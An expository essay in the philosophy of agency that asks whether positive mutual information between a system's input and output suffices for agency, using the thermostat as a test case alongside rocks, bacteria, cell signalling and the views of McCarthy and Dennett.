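# Is Positive Mutual Information Between Input and Output Enough for Agency? The Case of the Thermostat

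## Mutual information, thermostats and agency: the terms of the question

Mutual information is a quantity from information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another on average. Agency, in philosophy, is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely undergoing or producing effects. A simple proposal connects the two on the grounds that familiar agents respond to their surroundings and mutual information offers a way to measure responding. We will call a system responsive if I(Input; Output) is above zero, where the input is whatever reaches the system and the output is whatever it does.

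Responsiveness is a statistical property, defined without reference to goals, minds or action. The information criterion holds that every responsive system is an agent. The usual test case is the household thermostat, which is plainly responsive but which many people would hesitate to call an agent. Judging the case takes a little mathematics and some care with the words "agent" and "intentional", which each have several meanings.

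### Entropy and mutual information

Start with uncertainty about a single variable. Suppose Y can take several values, each with some probability p(y). Its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over all the values. Weissman (2024), in *Entropy, Relative Entropy, and Mutual Information*, builds this up from a "surprise" function. An outcome with probability p has surprise log₂(1/p), so rare outcomes score high and a certain outcome scores zero. Entropy is the average surprise. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.

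*Elements of Information Theory* (Cover and Thomas, 2006) illustrates the bit with a variable that has four possible values, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The variable's entropy is 1.75 bits. Someone who tries to find the value with yes-or-no questions, asking about the values from most to least likely, needs 1.75 questions on average, and no other strategy does better.

If a variable has only two values, with probabilities p and 1 − p, its entropy depends only on p and is usually written H(p). It reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 at p = 0 and p = 1. At p = 0.1 it is 0.469 bits.

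Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. To compute it, find the entropy of Y separately for each value of X, then average the results, giving each value of X a weight equal to its probability. Mutual information is the difference that knowing X makes:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Mutual information measures the average reduction in uncertainty, so a particular observation can still leave the observer less sure than before. In another of Cover and Thomas's examples, a variable starts with 0.544 bits of uncertainty. Observing a second variable removes all of it three-quarters of the time and raises it to a full bit the rest of the time. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.25 bits, so the mutual information is 0.294 bits.

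Mutual information is symmetric: I(X;Y) = I(Y;X). The reason is that the total uncertainty about a pair, H(X,Y), comes out the same in whichever order one counts it. It equals the uncertainty about X plus whatever then remains about Y, so H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) − H(X). Substituting this into the definition gives I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), and swapping X and Y there changes nothing. The measure therefore has no direction. A heater's state carries exactly as much information about the room as the room's state carries about the heater, and a positive value does not show which one affects the other, or whether some third thing drives both. (Directed information, a related measure that follows two sequences step by step, does separate the directions.)

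It is also never negative. To see why, rewrite it as

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ]

Here p(x,y) is the probability of a pair of values, and p(x)p(y) is the probability the pair would have if X and Y were independent. Inverting the fraction changes the sum to −I(X;Y), which is an average of logarithms. Because the logarithm curve bends downwards, an average of logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). The average of the inverted fraction is a sum of terms p(x)p(y), which is at most 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. So I(X;Y) is never negative, and it equals 0 only if the fraction is 1 for every pair, which means X and Y are independent.

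So "I(Input; Output) > 0" means that the output is statistically dependent on the input, however slightly.

Some researchers already use the measure this way for purposes unrelated to agency. *Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft-Matter Systems* (Attard, 2026) treats a material that reacts to a stimulus as an information channel, and uses I(X;Y) to measure how much information passes from stimulus to response. A material that does not respond scores zero. One example of a responsive material is a hydrogel that swells or shrinks with temperature, and the measurement does not require this response to count as an action. Attard reserves the word "responsive" for materials whose reaction depends only on the present stimulus. The debate about agency uses the word more broadly, neither requiring memory nor ruling it out.

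### The on/off thermostat

A basic thermostat has a sensor, such as a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes, and a switch that controls a heater. The owner chooses a set-point, the temperature to keep, say 20°C. The switch closes when the sensor's reading is below the set-point and opens when it is above, and the heater runs while the switch is closed. The heater warms the room, which changes the sensor's state, so the system's output alters its later input. Engineers call this arrangement feedback.

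For the calculation, let the input be "cold" (below the set-point) or "warm" (above it), and let the output be "heater on" or "heater off". This description is coarse, since the sensor's state may differ between 15 and 19 degrees while the heater's stays the same. With only two possible outputs, H(Y) cannot exceed 1 bit, so neither can the mutual information. Cover and Thomas prove a related general result, the data-processing inequality, which states that if X affects Z only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. At any one moment, then, each link in the chain from room to sensor to switch to heater can lose information about the room but cannot add any.

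Suppose also that the room is cold half the time. This is slightly artificial, because with feedback the thermostat itself helps determine how often the room is cold. A heater that never switched off, for example, would keep most rooms warm permanently. But fixing the figure at one half, as might be roughly true of a draughty room where people keep opening and closing the windows, lets us compare different switches on equal terms.

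These numbers depend on the assumption that the room is cold half the time. If it were cold only 10% of the time, a flawless switch would have 0.469 bits of mutual information, because the heater's state would be easier to guess in advance. If the room were always cold, the same switch would have 0 bits. A thermostat's mutual information therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its mechanism.

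### The thermostat in bits

A perfect switch turns the heater on whenever the room is cold and off whenever it is warm. If the room is cold half the time, an observer who has not checked it has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the heater is on. Checking the room removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between the room's temperature and the heater's state is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

If the switch instead gives the wrong output 10% of the time, equally often in a cold room and a warm one, it is a binary symmetric channel. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces this channel with a disk drive that flips a tenth of the bits it stores. The heater is still on half the time, so H(Y) is still 1 bit. Someone who knows the state of the room now has a 10% chance of guessing the heater's state wrongly, so H(Y|X) = H(0.1) = 0.469 bits. The mutual information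 is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The second formula gives the same answer. Cold-and-on and warm-and-off each occur 45% of the time, and the two mismatches each occur 5% of the time. If input and output were independent, each of the four pairs would occur 25% of the time. The sum is therefore 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531.

A 10% error rate removes nearly half the information because nothing marks the wrong outputs as wrong, so every output becomes a little unreliable.

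The same reasoning gives 1 − H(p) for any switch that errs with probability p in both kinds of room. The stuck switch in the table below needs a separate calculation because it errs only in warm rooms.

| Switch | Wrong outputs | I(Input; Output) | Responsive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 1 bit | Yes |
| Somewhat faulty | 10% | 0.531 bits | Yes |
| Nearly random | 49% | about 0.0003 bits | Yes |
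| Random, like a coin toss | 50% | 0 bits | No |
| Stuck on | 50%, all when the room is warm | 0 bits | No |
| Reversed | 100% | 1 bit | Yes |

The nearly random switch is right 51 times in 100, where a coin would be right 50 times. It would be useless as a thermostat, but it still passes the test of positive mutual information because the heater and the room are not quite independent. Even 0.0003 bits of mutual information is enough to communicate reliably. Shannon's channel coding theorem, which Cover and Thomas prove, shows that a noisy channel can carry messages with as few errors as one likes, so long as the rate stays below the channel's capacity. For a channel this noisy, that means roughly 3,500 uses for each reliable bit.

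The stuck switch and the random switch both have zero mutual information with the room, but for different reasons. A heater that is always on has H(Y) = 0, so there is no uncertainty for the room's state to reduce. The random heater goes on and off, but knowing the room's state does not help predict when, so H(Y|X) equals H(Y). Attard makes a similar distinction for materials, where one with plenty of internal activity can still be a "noisy non-responder".

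A reversed switch, which heats a warm room and leaves a cold one alone, has a full bit of mutual information because the state of the room exactly determines the state of the heater. Entropy depends only on probabilities, so swapping the outputs doesn't change the mutual information. The measure is therefore the same for a thermostat that keeps a room comfortable and one that makes it unbearable.

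### Sufficient and necessary conditions

A condition is sufficient for agency if everything that meets it is an agent, and necessary if every agent meets it. The two claims are easy to confuse, but different kinds of counterexample refute them.

Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, illustrates the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions with an example from the philosophy of mind. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano held that intentionality, the property of being about something, defines the mental. Speaks splits this thesis into two claims. If intentionality is necessary for mentality, then every mental state is about something, and itches and throbbing pains seem to be counterexamples. If intentionality is sufficient, then everything that is about something is a mental state, and words, maps and fuel gauges seem to be counterexamples. Each group of examples counts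 against only one of the two claims.

According to the information criterion, positive mutual information between input and output is sufficient for agency. A single responsive thing that is not an agent would refute it, and the thermostat is the candidate counterexample. An agent whose outputs carried no information about its inputs would refute only the separate claim that agency requires responsiveness. Even if the thermostat does refute the criterion, responsiveness might still be one ingredient of agency.

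### Senses of agency and intentionality

Whether the thermostat is a counterexample depends on what an agent is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* mentions a very broad sense in which agents are almost everywhere, because things that interact causally act on each other. A thermostat is an agent in that sense, as is a stone that breaks a window, but the dispute is about a narrower sense of agency.

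The standard philosophical account goes back to G. E. M. Anscombe and Donald Davidson, writing in the 1950s and 1960s. It explains action in terms of intentional action, which it ties closely to acting for a reason. Someone who wants light and believes that pressing a switch will produce it has a reason to press the switch. Davidson's causal version adds that the desire and belief must cause the movement in the right way. He illustrates why with a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope. The thought of letting go unnerves the climber so much that the rope slips. His mental states cause the movement they favoured, but he does not perform the action of letting go. On the standard account, a thermostat could be an agent only if something in it counted as a belief and something as a desire.

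Work on simpler organisms has produced a less demanding notion of agency, based on pursuing a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "minimal agency", which Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009. On their view, an agent is a unified thing, distinguishable from its environment, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm (a standard by which behaviour counts as succeeding or failing). They think bacteria qualify, without supposing that bacteria mentally represent their goals. This account need not conflict with the standard one, which may describe a single important kind of agency, the intentional kind, and leave room for more basic kinds. A thermostat's set-point at least resembles a goal, but a minimal agent must also adaptively regulate its interaction with its environment and maintain itself through its metabolism. The encyclopedia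 notes that artificial systems lack even minimal agency on these terms, which rules out the thermostat.

"Intentionality" means being directed at or about something, though it sounds like the noun for doing things on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. An intention is only one of the mental states that have this directedness, as Speaks points out. Beliefs and desires have it too. The needle of a fuel gauge is about the fuel in the tank, but it does nothing on purpose. Philosophers often call such aboutness derived, since it comes from the people who make and read the gauge.

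Whether someone does something intentionally depends on how the event relates to their aims. Suppose someone turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. On Anscombe's and Davidson's view, this is one event, intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar". Denying that a thermostat's sensor is about the temperature is therefore different from denying that the thermostat heats the room on purpose.

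Agency is also distinct from consciousness, which is the capacity to have experiences. Defenders of the standard account do not require an agent to consider its reasons consciously. A driver who changes gear out of habit while talking has still acted. The biological notion of agency covers bacteria without assuming that they feel anything. So although a thermostat probably feels nothing, that does not settle whether it is an agent unless someone shows that agency requires experience.

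## What the definition of responsiveness claims, and the argument from the thermostat

Calling a system responsive whenever I(Input; Output) > 0 stipulates how to use a word, and no discovery about the world can show that definition to be false. Physicists define work as force multiplied by distance, so a person who holds a heavy suitcase motionless does no work on it. The person's aching arm is a reason to prefer another word, but it doesn't refute the definition. A thermostat can't refute the definition of responsiveness either, because it meets that definition.

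The information criterion can be refuted because the word "agent" already has a use. If all responsive systems are agents, then so are thermostats, bacteria and everything else that responds. The definition of responsiveness doesn't imply this criterion, but it is easy to move from one to the other by accident. People and dogs are agents and respond to their surroundings, which may suggest that responding makes them agents. That doesn't follow, because things that aren't agents can share a trait with agents, as tables share four legs with dogs.

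Attard's work on materials makes extensive use of the measure without making that step. Besides responsive materials, Attard describes adaptive and intelligent ones. In an adaptive material, the response to a stimulus also depends on an internal state set by earlier stimuli, as when a material releases insulin at a rate that reflects its recent exposure to glucose. In an intelligent material, the response depends on the material's own past outputs as well. Attard calls this use of "intelligent" "an operational engineering definition, not a cognitive one". Attard also distinguishes the amount of information from its meaning, so a graphics chip and a bacterium can be placed on the same scale of energy per bit without implying that they do equivalent things.

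### The argument in premises

The argument against the information criterion is short:

1. A working thermostat has positive mutual information between its input and its output.
2. A thermostat is not an agent.
3. Therefore, positive mutual information is not sufficient for agency.

The conclusion follows, because if every responsive system were an agent, the thermostat would be one too, which premise 2 denies. It is also hard to dispute that a working thermostat is responsive. A thermostat in a permanently cold room is an exception, but the argument needs only one example, such as a thermostat in an ordinary house.

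The argument therefore depends nearly entirely on whether the thermostat is an agent. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) appeal to intuition. They think most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent, and they argue that this is because it cannot evaluate alternatives or act on them with intentionality, and "merely reacts". They acknowledge that some accounts define agency by what a system is able to do, and that these would count at least a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent.

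*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by applying a theory of agency. It treats the set-point as a minimal mandate, something for the thermostat to uphold. But the thermostat only compares two temperatures, and the theory requires an agent to also weigh how much the difference matters in the circumstances. The thermostat therefore falls short of what the paper calls the agenthood minimum, and counts as a "delegated system" rather than a delegated agent.

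If the argument rests on an intuition, it persuades only people who share that intuition. If it rests on a theory that agents must weigh significance, the thermostat is unnecessary, because the theory already entails that mutual information is not enough. The argument then also gives people who reject the theory no reason to change their minds. It is most useful to someone who is surer about thermostats than about any general theory of agency.

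Those who accept the thermostat as a very simple agent reject premise 2. Requiring information to flow both ways, from the surroundings to the system and back, means giving up the information criterion, but it also casts doubt on premise 2, because a thermostat's heater changes the room. People who think that an agent must change how it responds, represent its situation, or act for its own continued existence generally agree that the thermostat is not an agent, but disagree about what it lacks. If agency depends on the observer, premise 2 is neither true nor false until someone specifies a reference frame. All of these views are compatible with the thermostat being responsive. The argument also does not depend on whether there could be agents with zero mutual information.

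### Thermometers and warm rocks

Thermometers and rocks are also counterexamples. A thermometer's reading carries information about the temperature. A rock in the sun gives off more heat than a rock in the shade, so its output carries information about the sunlight that reaches it. Both are responsive, so both qualify as agents under the information criterion.

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) has a formula that shows how a thing can score well on information without acting at all. It considers an observation S, an action A and an outcome S′, and defines a quantity called bi-predictability:

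P = I(S,A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

The numerator is the information that the observation and the action together carry about the outcome. It is the sum of I(S;S′), which measures how well the observation alone predicts the outcome, and I(A;S′|S), which is what the action adds. A passive physical system has no action variable, so H(A) = 0 and the second term is zero, but the first can still be positive. Suppose a rock is warm half the time and cool half the time, and is in the same state an hour later with 90% probability. Then I(S;S′) is 0.531 bits, the two entropies add up to 2 bits, and P is about 0.27, all of it due to the predictability of the rock's own temperature.

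A defender of the criterion might reply that the rock's heat isn't an output, because the rock isn't doing anything. But the heat is an output if "output" covers any effect that a system has. If the word covers only what a system does, and not what merely happens in it, then we have to tell the two apart before measuring anything. To do that, we would already need the distinction between agents and other things that the criterion was meant to supply.

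The rock is the safer counterexample to the information criterion, because far fewer people will defend the agency of rocks than of thermostats. The thermostat is more telling because it also tests stronger criteria. If the defender adds the requirement that a system's output change its own later input, the thermostat still qualifies, but a thermometer does not, because it has almost no effect on the temperature it measures. Requiring a target as well would exclude the rock but not the thermostat, which has a set-point. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* gives the thermostat partial credit for feedback because it senses the effect of its own switching. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025) counts it as a minimal observer because it senses a temperature, compares it with a set-point and acts on the result.

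Each feature that makes the thermostat a test of these stronger criteria also makes it look more like an agent, so the claim that it isn't an agent becomes easier to question.

### Direction, common causes and use

Rocks and thermometers pass the test partly because mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't indicate which variable affects the other. This is a problem whenever a system's own behaviour produces its input, as happens with the bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

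*E. coli* finds food by chemotaxis, which means moving along a chemical gradient. It swims in fairly straight runs and tumbles into a random new direction between them. When the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, it tends to run for longer before it tumbles, and so drifts towards the source. The relevant input is the rate at which the logarithm of the concentration changes along the cell's path. If the gradient doesn't change with time, all of this change comes from the cell's swimming. A cell that could not sense the chemical would still encounter rising concentrations when it swam up the gradient and falling ones when it swam down.

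Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, rejected the plain mutual information rate between signal and behaviour as a measure of what the cell picks up, because it is above zero even for cells that do not respond. They split the rate into two directed parts, the influence of behaviour on the signal and the influence of the signal on behaviour. Only the second has to be positive for the cell to climb the gradient. The definition of responsiveness still counts the insensitive cell as responsive, which doesn't make the definition false, but its name starts to become misleading.

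A common cause can also produce mutual information between variables that don't influence each other. In a simple case from *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006), a variable W takes the value 0 or 1 at random, and X and Y each copy it. X and Y then have 1 bit of mutual information, although neither affects the other.

A heater with no sensor can be in the same position. Suppose a timer switches it on at dusk and off at dawn, night takes up half of all hours, and it is cold outdoors during 90% of night hours and 10% of day hours. The heater's state then has 0.531 bits of mutual information with the outdoor temperature. The faulty thermostat, which gave the wrong output 10% of the time, had the same amount with the temperature of its room. An observer who had only this figure could not tell which device senses the temperature.

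*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) concludes that mutual information is not in general a suitable measure of causal strength. It raises a similar objection to directed information, so splitting the total into directions, as Mattingly and colleagues did, does not fully solve the problem.

Mutual information also doesn't depend on what a system uses the information for, as the reversed thermostat illustrates. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) prove a more general version in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*. In their task, a fair coin determines the challenge on each trial. A sensor reads the challenge, a memory holds the reading and an actuator produces a response, which succeeds if it matches the challenge. The sensor and the actuator each err 10% of the time, and the memory errs 5% of the time. A corrective controller selects the response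 that matches the reading in memory, and an inverting controller selects the opposite response.

Reversing a bit loses no information, so both controllers transmit 0.531 bits across the sensor, 0.714 across the memory and 0.531 across the actuator. But they succeed at very different rates. A link that errs with probability e multiplies the controller's advantage over guessing by 1 − 2e, and here the three factors multiply to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.576. The corrective controller therefore succeeds with probability (1 + 0.576)/2 = 0.788, and the inverting controller with probability 0.212. LuValle and colleagues simulated 100,000 trials for each controller and got the same figures to three decimal places. Any formula that takes only these amounts of information as input must give both controllers the same value, even though one usually succeeds and the other usually fails.

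The mathematics can be extended to account for a system's use of information. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) examines which correlations between a system and its environment help the system to keep existing. It scrambles some of the correlations and calculates whether this changes the system's chances of continuing to exist. Semantic efficiency is the paper's term for the share of the mutual information that makes a causal difference to those chances. But a criterion built on this quantity would differ from the information criterion, because it would judge a system mainly by its survival and only secondarily by its information.

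### Measuring under intervention

Setting the input from outside, instead of just observing it, addresses the problem of direction and common causes. Ay and Polani compare this to putting dye in a river to see where the water goes. An experimenter replaces whatever normally determines X with independently chosen values, then measures how much information those values carry about Y, which they call information flow. If the flow from X to Y is positive, there must be a causal path from X to Y.

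We can apply this to the heater by tossing a coin every hour, warming or chilling the air around it according to the result, and recording whether it is on. The heater with the timer runs on the same schedule whatever the temperature, so its score falls from 0.531 bits to zero. The perfect thermostat scores 1 bit, and would do so even if it came from a room that was always cold, where its ordinary mutual information was zero, because the experiment supplies the variation that the room lacked. The score therefore depends much less on the weather than ordinary mutual information does, and much more on the mechanism.

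The amount of mutual information between input and output depends on how the experimenter chooses the inputs. In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) use information theory to measure how finely a cause controls its effect, and show that this measure is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. An experimenter who warms the sensor in 99 of 100 trials will find less mutual information than one who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to warm it. The choice matters less for whether the mutual information is above zero. As long as every input has some chance of being chosen, the mutual information will be positive if any two inputs lead to different probabilities of the heater being on.

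A subtler problem is that, even under intervention, the score can depend on what the experimenter counts as the input. LuValle and colleagues consider an output that depends on whether two independent random bits differ. Stair lights with a switch on each floor work this way. If people flip both switches at random, the state of the light carries no information about either switch alone, but one full bit about the pair. A test that varied one switch and left the other to chance would therefore detect no response.

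Intervening also disturbs the system. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) notes that it is unclear how far such measures capture the flow of information in an undisturbed system. A thermostat normally operates in a feedback loop, and chilling the sensor by hand breaks that loop, so the test measures only the switch. Mattingly and colleagues faced the same difficulty with bacteria. They measured the response of cells held in place, so that swimming could not alter the signal, and then combined the result with separate recordings of freely swimming cells.

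With these qualifications, the repaired measure defines responsiveness better than the original, because it excludes the timer and the insensitive bacterium, which only seemed to respond. It helps the information criterion much less. If a lamp pointed at a rock is switched on and off by coin toss, the rock will warm and cool accordingly. If a thermometer is placed at random in hot or cold water, its reading will follow the water's temperature. The rock, the thermometer and the thermostat all respond causally to their inputs, so if they are not agents, causal information is not sufficient for agency either.

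### Raising the threshold

Perhaps a threshold of zero is too low, which seems plausible given the nearly random switch, with its 0.0003 bits. A threshold of 1 bit looks principled because that is the least information with which a system can tell two signals apart without error. But *Limits on information transduction through amplitude and frequency regulation* notes that 1 bit doesn't guarantee this. A system may spread the same bit over several signals and tell none of them apart reliably.

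The bigger difficulty is that living things often have less information than simple devices. In *Information Transduction Capacity of Noisy Biochemical Signaling Networks* (2011), Cheong, Rhee and colleagues exposed mouse cells to different concentrations of TNF, a molecule that triggers inflammation. Thirty minutes later they measured how much of a protein called NF-κB had moved into each cell's nucleus, where it switches genes on. Responses varied a great deal between cells at the same concentration. From thousands of cells, the team calculated that one cell's response could carry at most 0.92 bits of information about the concentration, whatever mix of concentrations the cells might meet. A cell can therefore do little more than register whether TNF is present.

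A second protein in the same cells, ATF-2, carried at most 0.85 bits. The two proteins together carried 1.05 bits, less than the 1.27 the team expected from independent pathways, because both receive the signal through the same receptors and so share the receptors' noise. The most reliable system the team examined, in fruit fly embryos, reached 1.61 bits. A perfect on/off thermostat carries 1 bit, more than either protein alone at thirty minutes.

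*E. coli* is the better example of a whole organism pursuing something. Mattingly and colleagues exposed hundreds of immobilised cells to small increases and decreases in an attractant, and used fluorescent tags to track the activity of an enzyme near the start of the signalling pathway. They also recorded how much this activity fluctuated when the concentration stayed constant. From these measurements and the swimming data, they calculated an information rate of 0.22g² bits per second, where g is the steepness of the gradient per millimetre. They tested the cells' swimming in gradients of 0.1 to 0.4 per millimetre, which correspond to rates of 0.002 to 0.035 bits per second.

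In shallow gradients, a typical cell gets about 0.01 bits per second, or one bit every minute or two. It would need about 1 bit per second to establish whether the concentration was rising or falling before each decision to tumble. It still climbs the gradient because a slight bias adds up over many runs. Mattingly and colleagues proved that the highest possible climbing speed grows with the square root of the information rate, and that 0.01 bits per second is enough to climb at about 6% of swimming speed. The cells they tracked reached 66% of the highest speed possible at their information rate.

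The environment offers much more information than this low rate reflects. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) calculated how much a cell could learn from a perfect record of the molecules that reach it. In shallow gradients, the cells encode about a hundredth of that amount, mostly because of noise in their own signalling.

For comparison, if each pixel in a million-pixel camera contributes only a hundredth of a bit after allowing for noise and repetition, each picture carries 10,000 bits about the scene. A digital thermometer that shows tenths of a degree from 0 to 39.9°C has 400 possible readings. If all are equally likely and the thermometer makes no errors, each reading carries log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits.

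| System | Information about the input | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 10,000 bits per picture | Illustrative calculation |
| Digital thermometer | 8.6 bits per reading | Illustrative calculation |
| Perfect on/off thermostat | 1 bit per reading | Room cold half the time |
| Mouse cell (NF-κB at 30 minutes) | at most 0.92 bits per response | Cheong and colleagues |
| *E. coli* in a shallow gradient | about 0.01 bits per second | Mattingly and colleagues |

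The bacterium's figure is a rate, so it can't be compared directly with the others. But a thermostat that took one reading a minute, in a room whose state was unpredictable from one minute to the next, would have a rate of 0.017 bits per second, about the same as the bacterium's. A camera that took one picture a minute would have a rate of 167 bits per second.

No threshold can sort these systems the way most people would want. One low enough to admit *E. coli* also admits the camera, the thermometer and probably the thermostat, and one high enough to exclude the camera also excludes the bacterium by a wide margin. Oddly, a threshold of 1.7 bits would count a group of 14 mouse cells as an agent but none of the cells in it. Cheong and colleagues found that 14 such cells responding together can carry up to 1.8 bits, while their highest estimate for a single cell is 1.64 bits, for NF-κB activity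 added up over about ten hours.

A juror's vote is about as clear a case of agency as there is, even for someone who doubts that bacteria are agents. After weeks of evidence, the juror votes guilty or not guilty. Because only two votes are possible, the mutual information between the vote and everything said in court cannot exceed 1 bit. A thermometer reading carries more information than that about its input.

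The threshold might vary with the task, so that a system needs enough information for what it is trying to do. LuValle and colleagues prove something close to this for regulation. If the challenge is a fair coin toss, no single response works every time, and there is no other route from challenge to response, then a controller with an error rate ε below one half must carry at least 1 − H(ε) bits across every link. An error rate of 21.2%, for instance, requires at least 0.255 bits. They take this to show that causal information is a resource this kind of regulation needs, but they deny that it measures agency. Their inverting controller meets the same requirement at every link, yet gives the wrong response nearly four times in five. A criterion that ruled it out would have to specify which responses count as correct, so it would need a norm as well as a quantity of information.

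## The view that a thermostat is a very simple agent

A thermostat has something like a norm. If the set-point is 20°C, heating a room at 15°C counts as a success and heating one at 25°C counts as a failure. Some people who accept the thermostat as a very simple agent also argue that it has beliefs and a goal, which explain why the heater comes on. If they are right, the thermostat may qualify as an agent even on the standard account, which ties action to beliefs and desires, and it is no longer a counterexample to the information criterion.

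### Three beliefs and a goal

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, a computer scientist and one of the founders of AI research, considers a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree colder than the set-point, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribes three possible beliefs to the thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about the weather, the battle of Waterloo, its own beliefs, or even whether the heat is on.

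For McCarthy, ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people understand the machine, predict what it will do or repair it. Ascribing beliefs is easiest for machines we understand completely, but most useful for those we don't. For example, if a shared computer won't run one user's program, a technician might guess that the system believes the program has just run, or that the user's quota has run out, and can often test these guesses while knowing little about how the system works inside. McCarthy concedes that nobody needs such help with a simple thermostat, but maintains that the ascription is still legitimate, "partly as a provocation" to people who consider such talk sloppy.

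Talk of a thermostat's beliefs has some use in diagnosing heating faults. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold there or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck.

McCarthy proposes criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs, so that beliefs can't be ascribed to just anything. The beliefs should be fairly consistent with each other and should change in reasonable ways, for instance in response to observations. The machine should tend to do what it believes will achieve its goals. A smaller set of beliefs is better than a larger one that explains no more, so we should ascribe none to a stone that never changes or does anything. Complexity alone isn't enough to meet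 these criteria. A car is more complex than a thermostat, but it is hard to find any beliefs or goals to ascribe to it. The thermostat meets the criteria better, because its three beliefs come from observation and lead to action that suits its goal. The same beliefs can also be ascribed to thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways.

This is not quite enough for agency on the standard account, because McCarthy's thermostat has no belief that turning on the heater will warm the room. McCarthy also suggests that a machine intends an action if it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise, and a thermostat with no belief about whether the heat is on doesn't meet that condition. On his test for deliberate action, an output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. If we treat the set-point as an intention,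 a thermostat that turns the heater on at 18°C with a set-point of 20°C passes this test, because it would have left the heater off with a set-point of 15°C.

### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) defends attributing beliefs to thermostats as part of a general theory of belief. He describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores most of the physical details and assumes that the system will behave as designed. Most people predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent.

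A predictor using the intentional stance first works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. This is usually every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. The predictor then works out what the system ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C and the room has just warmed up to 21°C. Its sensor has been in contact with the air, so it ought to believe that the room is warm enough. Its purpose is to keep the room at 20°C, so it ought to want that. The predictor correctly concludes that it will turn off the heater.

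According to Dennett, all there is to being a believer in the fullest sense is behaving in ways that the intentional strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously". The strategy works best on people, but it also works on clams and chess computers. It even works a little on lightning, which an electrician described to Dennett as wanting to find the best way to the ground.

Dennett argues that his theory doesn't have the absurd implication that a lectern has beliefs and desires, even though it behaves exactly as if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He says that the intentional stance doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do, because we already knew that it would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

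Dennett argues that even if an engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, the pattern that the intentional stance describes may still be there. He uses a thought experiment that he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians can predict everything people do by tracking subatomic particles, so that we are to them as thermostats are to engineers. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, countless other finger movements and sounds would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett thinks the Martians would not see what these have in common unless they thought in terms of beliefs and desires. People are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but Dennett thinks that how well it works is an objective fact.

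This defence is much more convincing for the stockbroker than for the thermostat. Different thermostats do share a pattern, but the design stance already describes it by saying that the device turns on the heat when the temperature is below the set-point. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses a "unity condition" that shows the difference. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many stimuli. These behaviours probably have no physiological feature in common that the animal's other behaviours lack, so only the desire for food unites them. In a basic thermostat, a single mechanism explains every closing of the switch, so a desire isn't needed to unite them.

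### Enriching the thermostat

Dennett thinks a thermostat's beliefs are minimal. He first grants it about half a dozen, including one that McCarthy left out, that it should turn on the boiler if it wants the room warmer. He then withdraws most of these, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With different attachments, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, it believes that something is too F or too G, and that it should do K to make the thing more F. Nothing inside the mechanism determines whether F means warm, full or fast.

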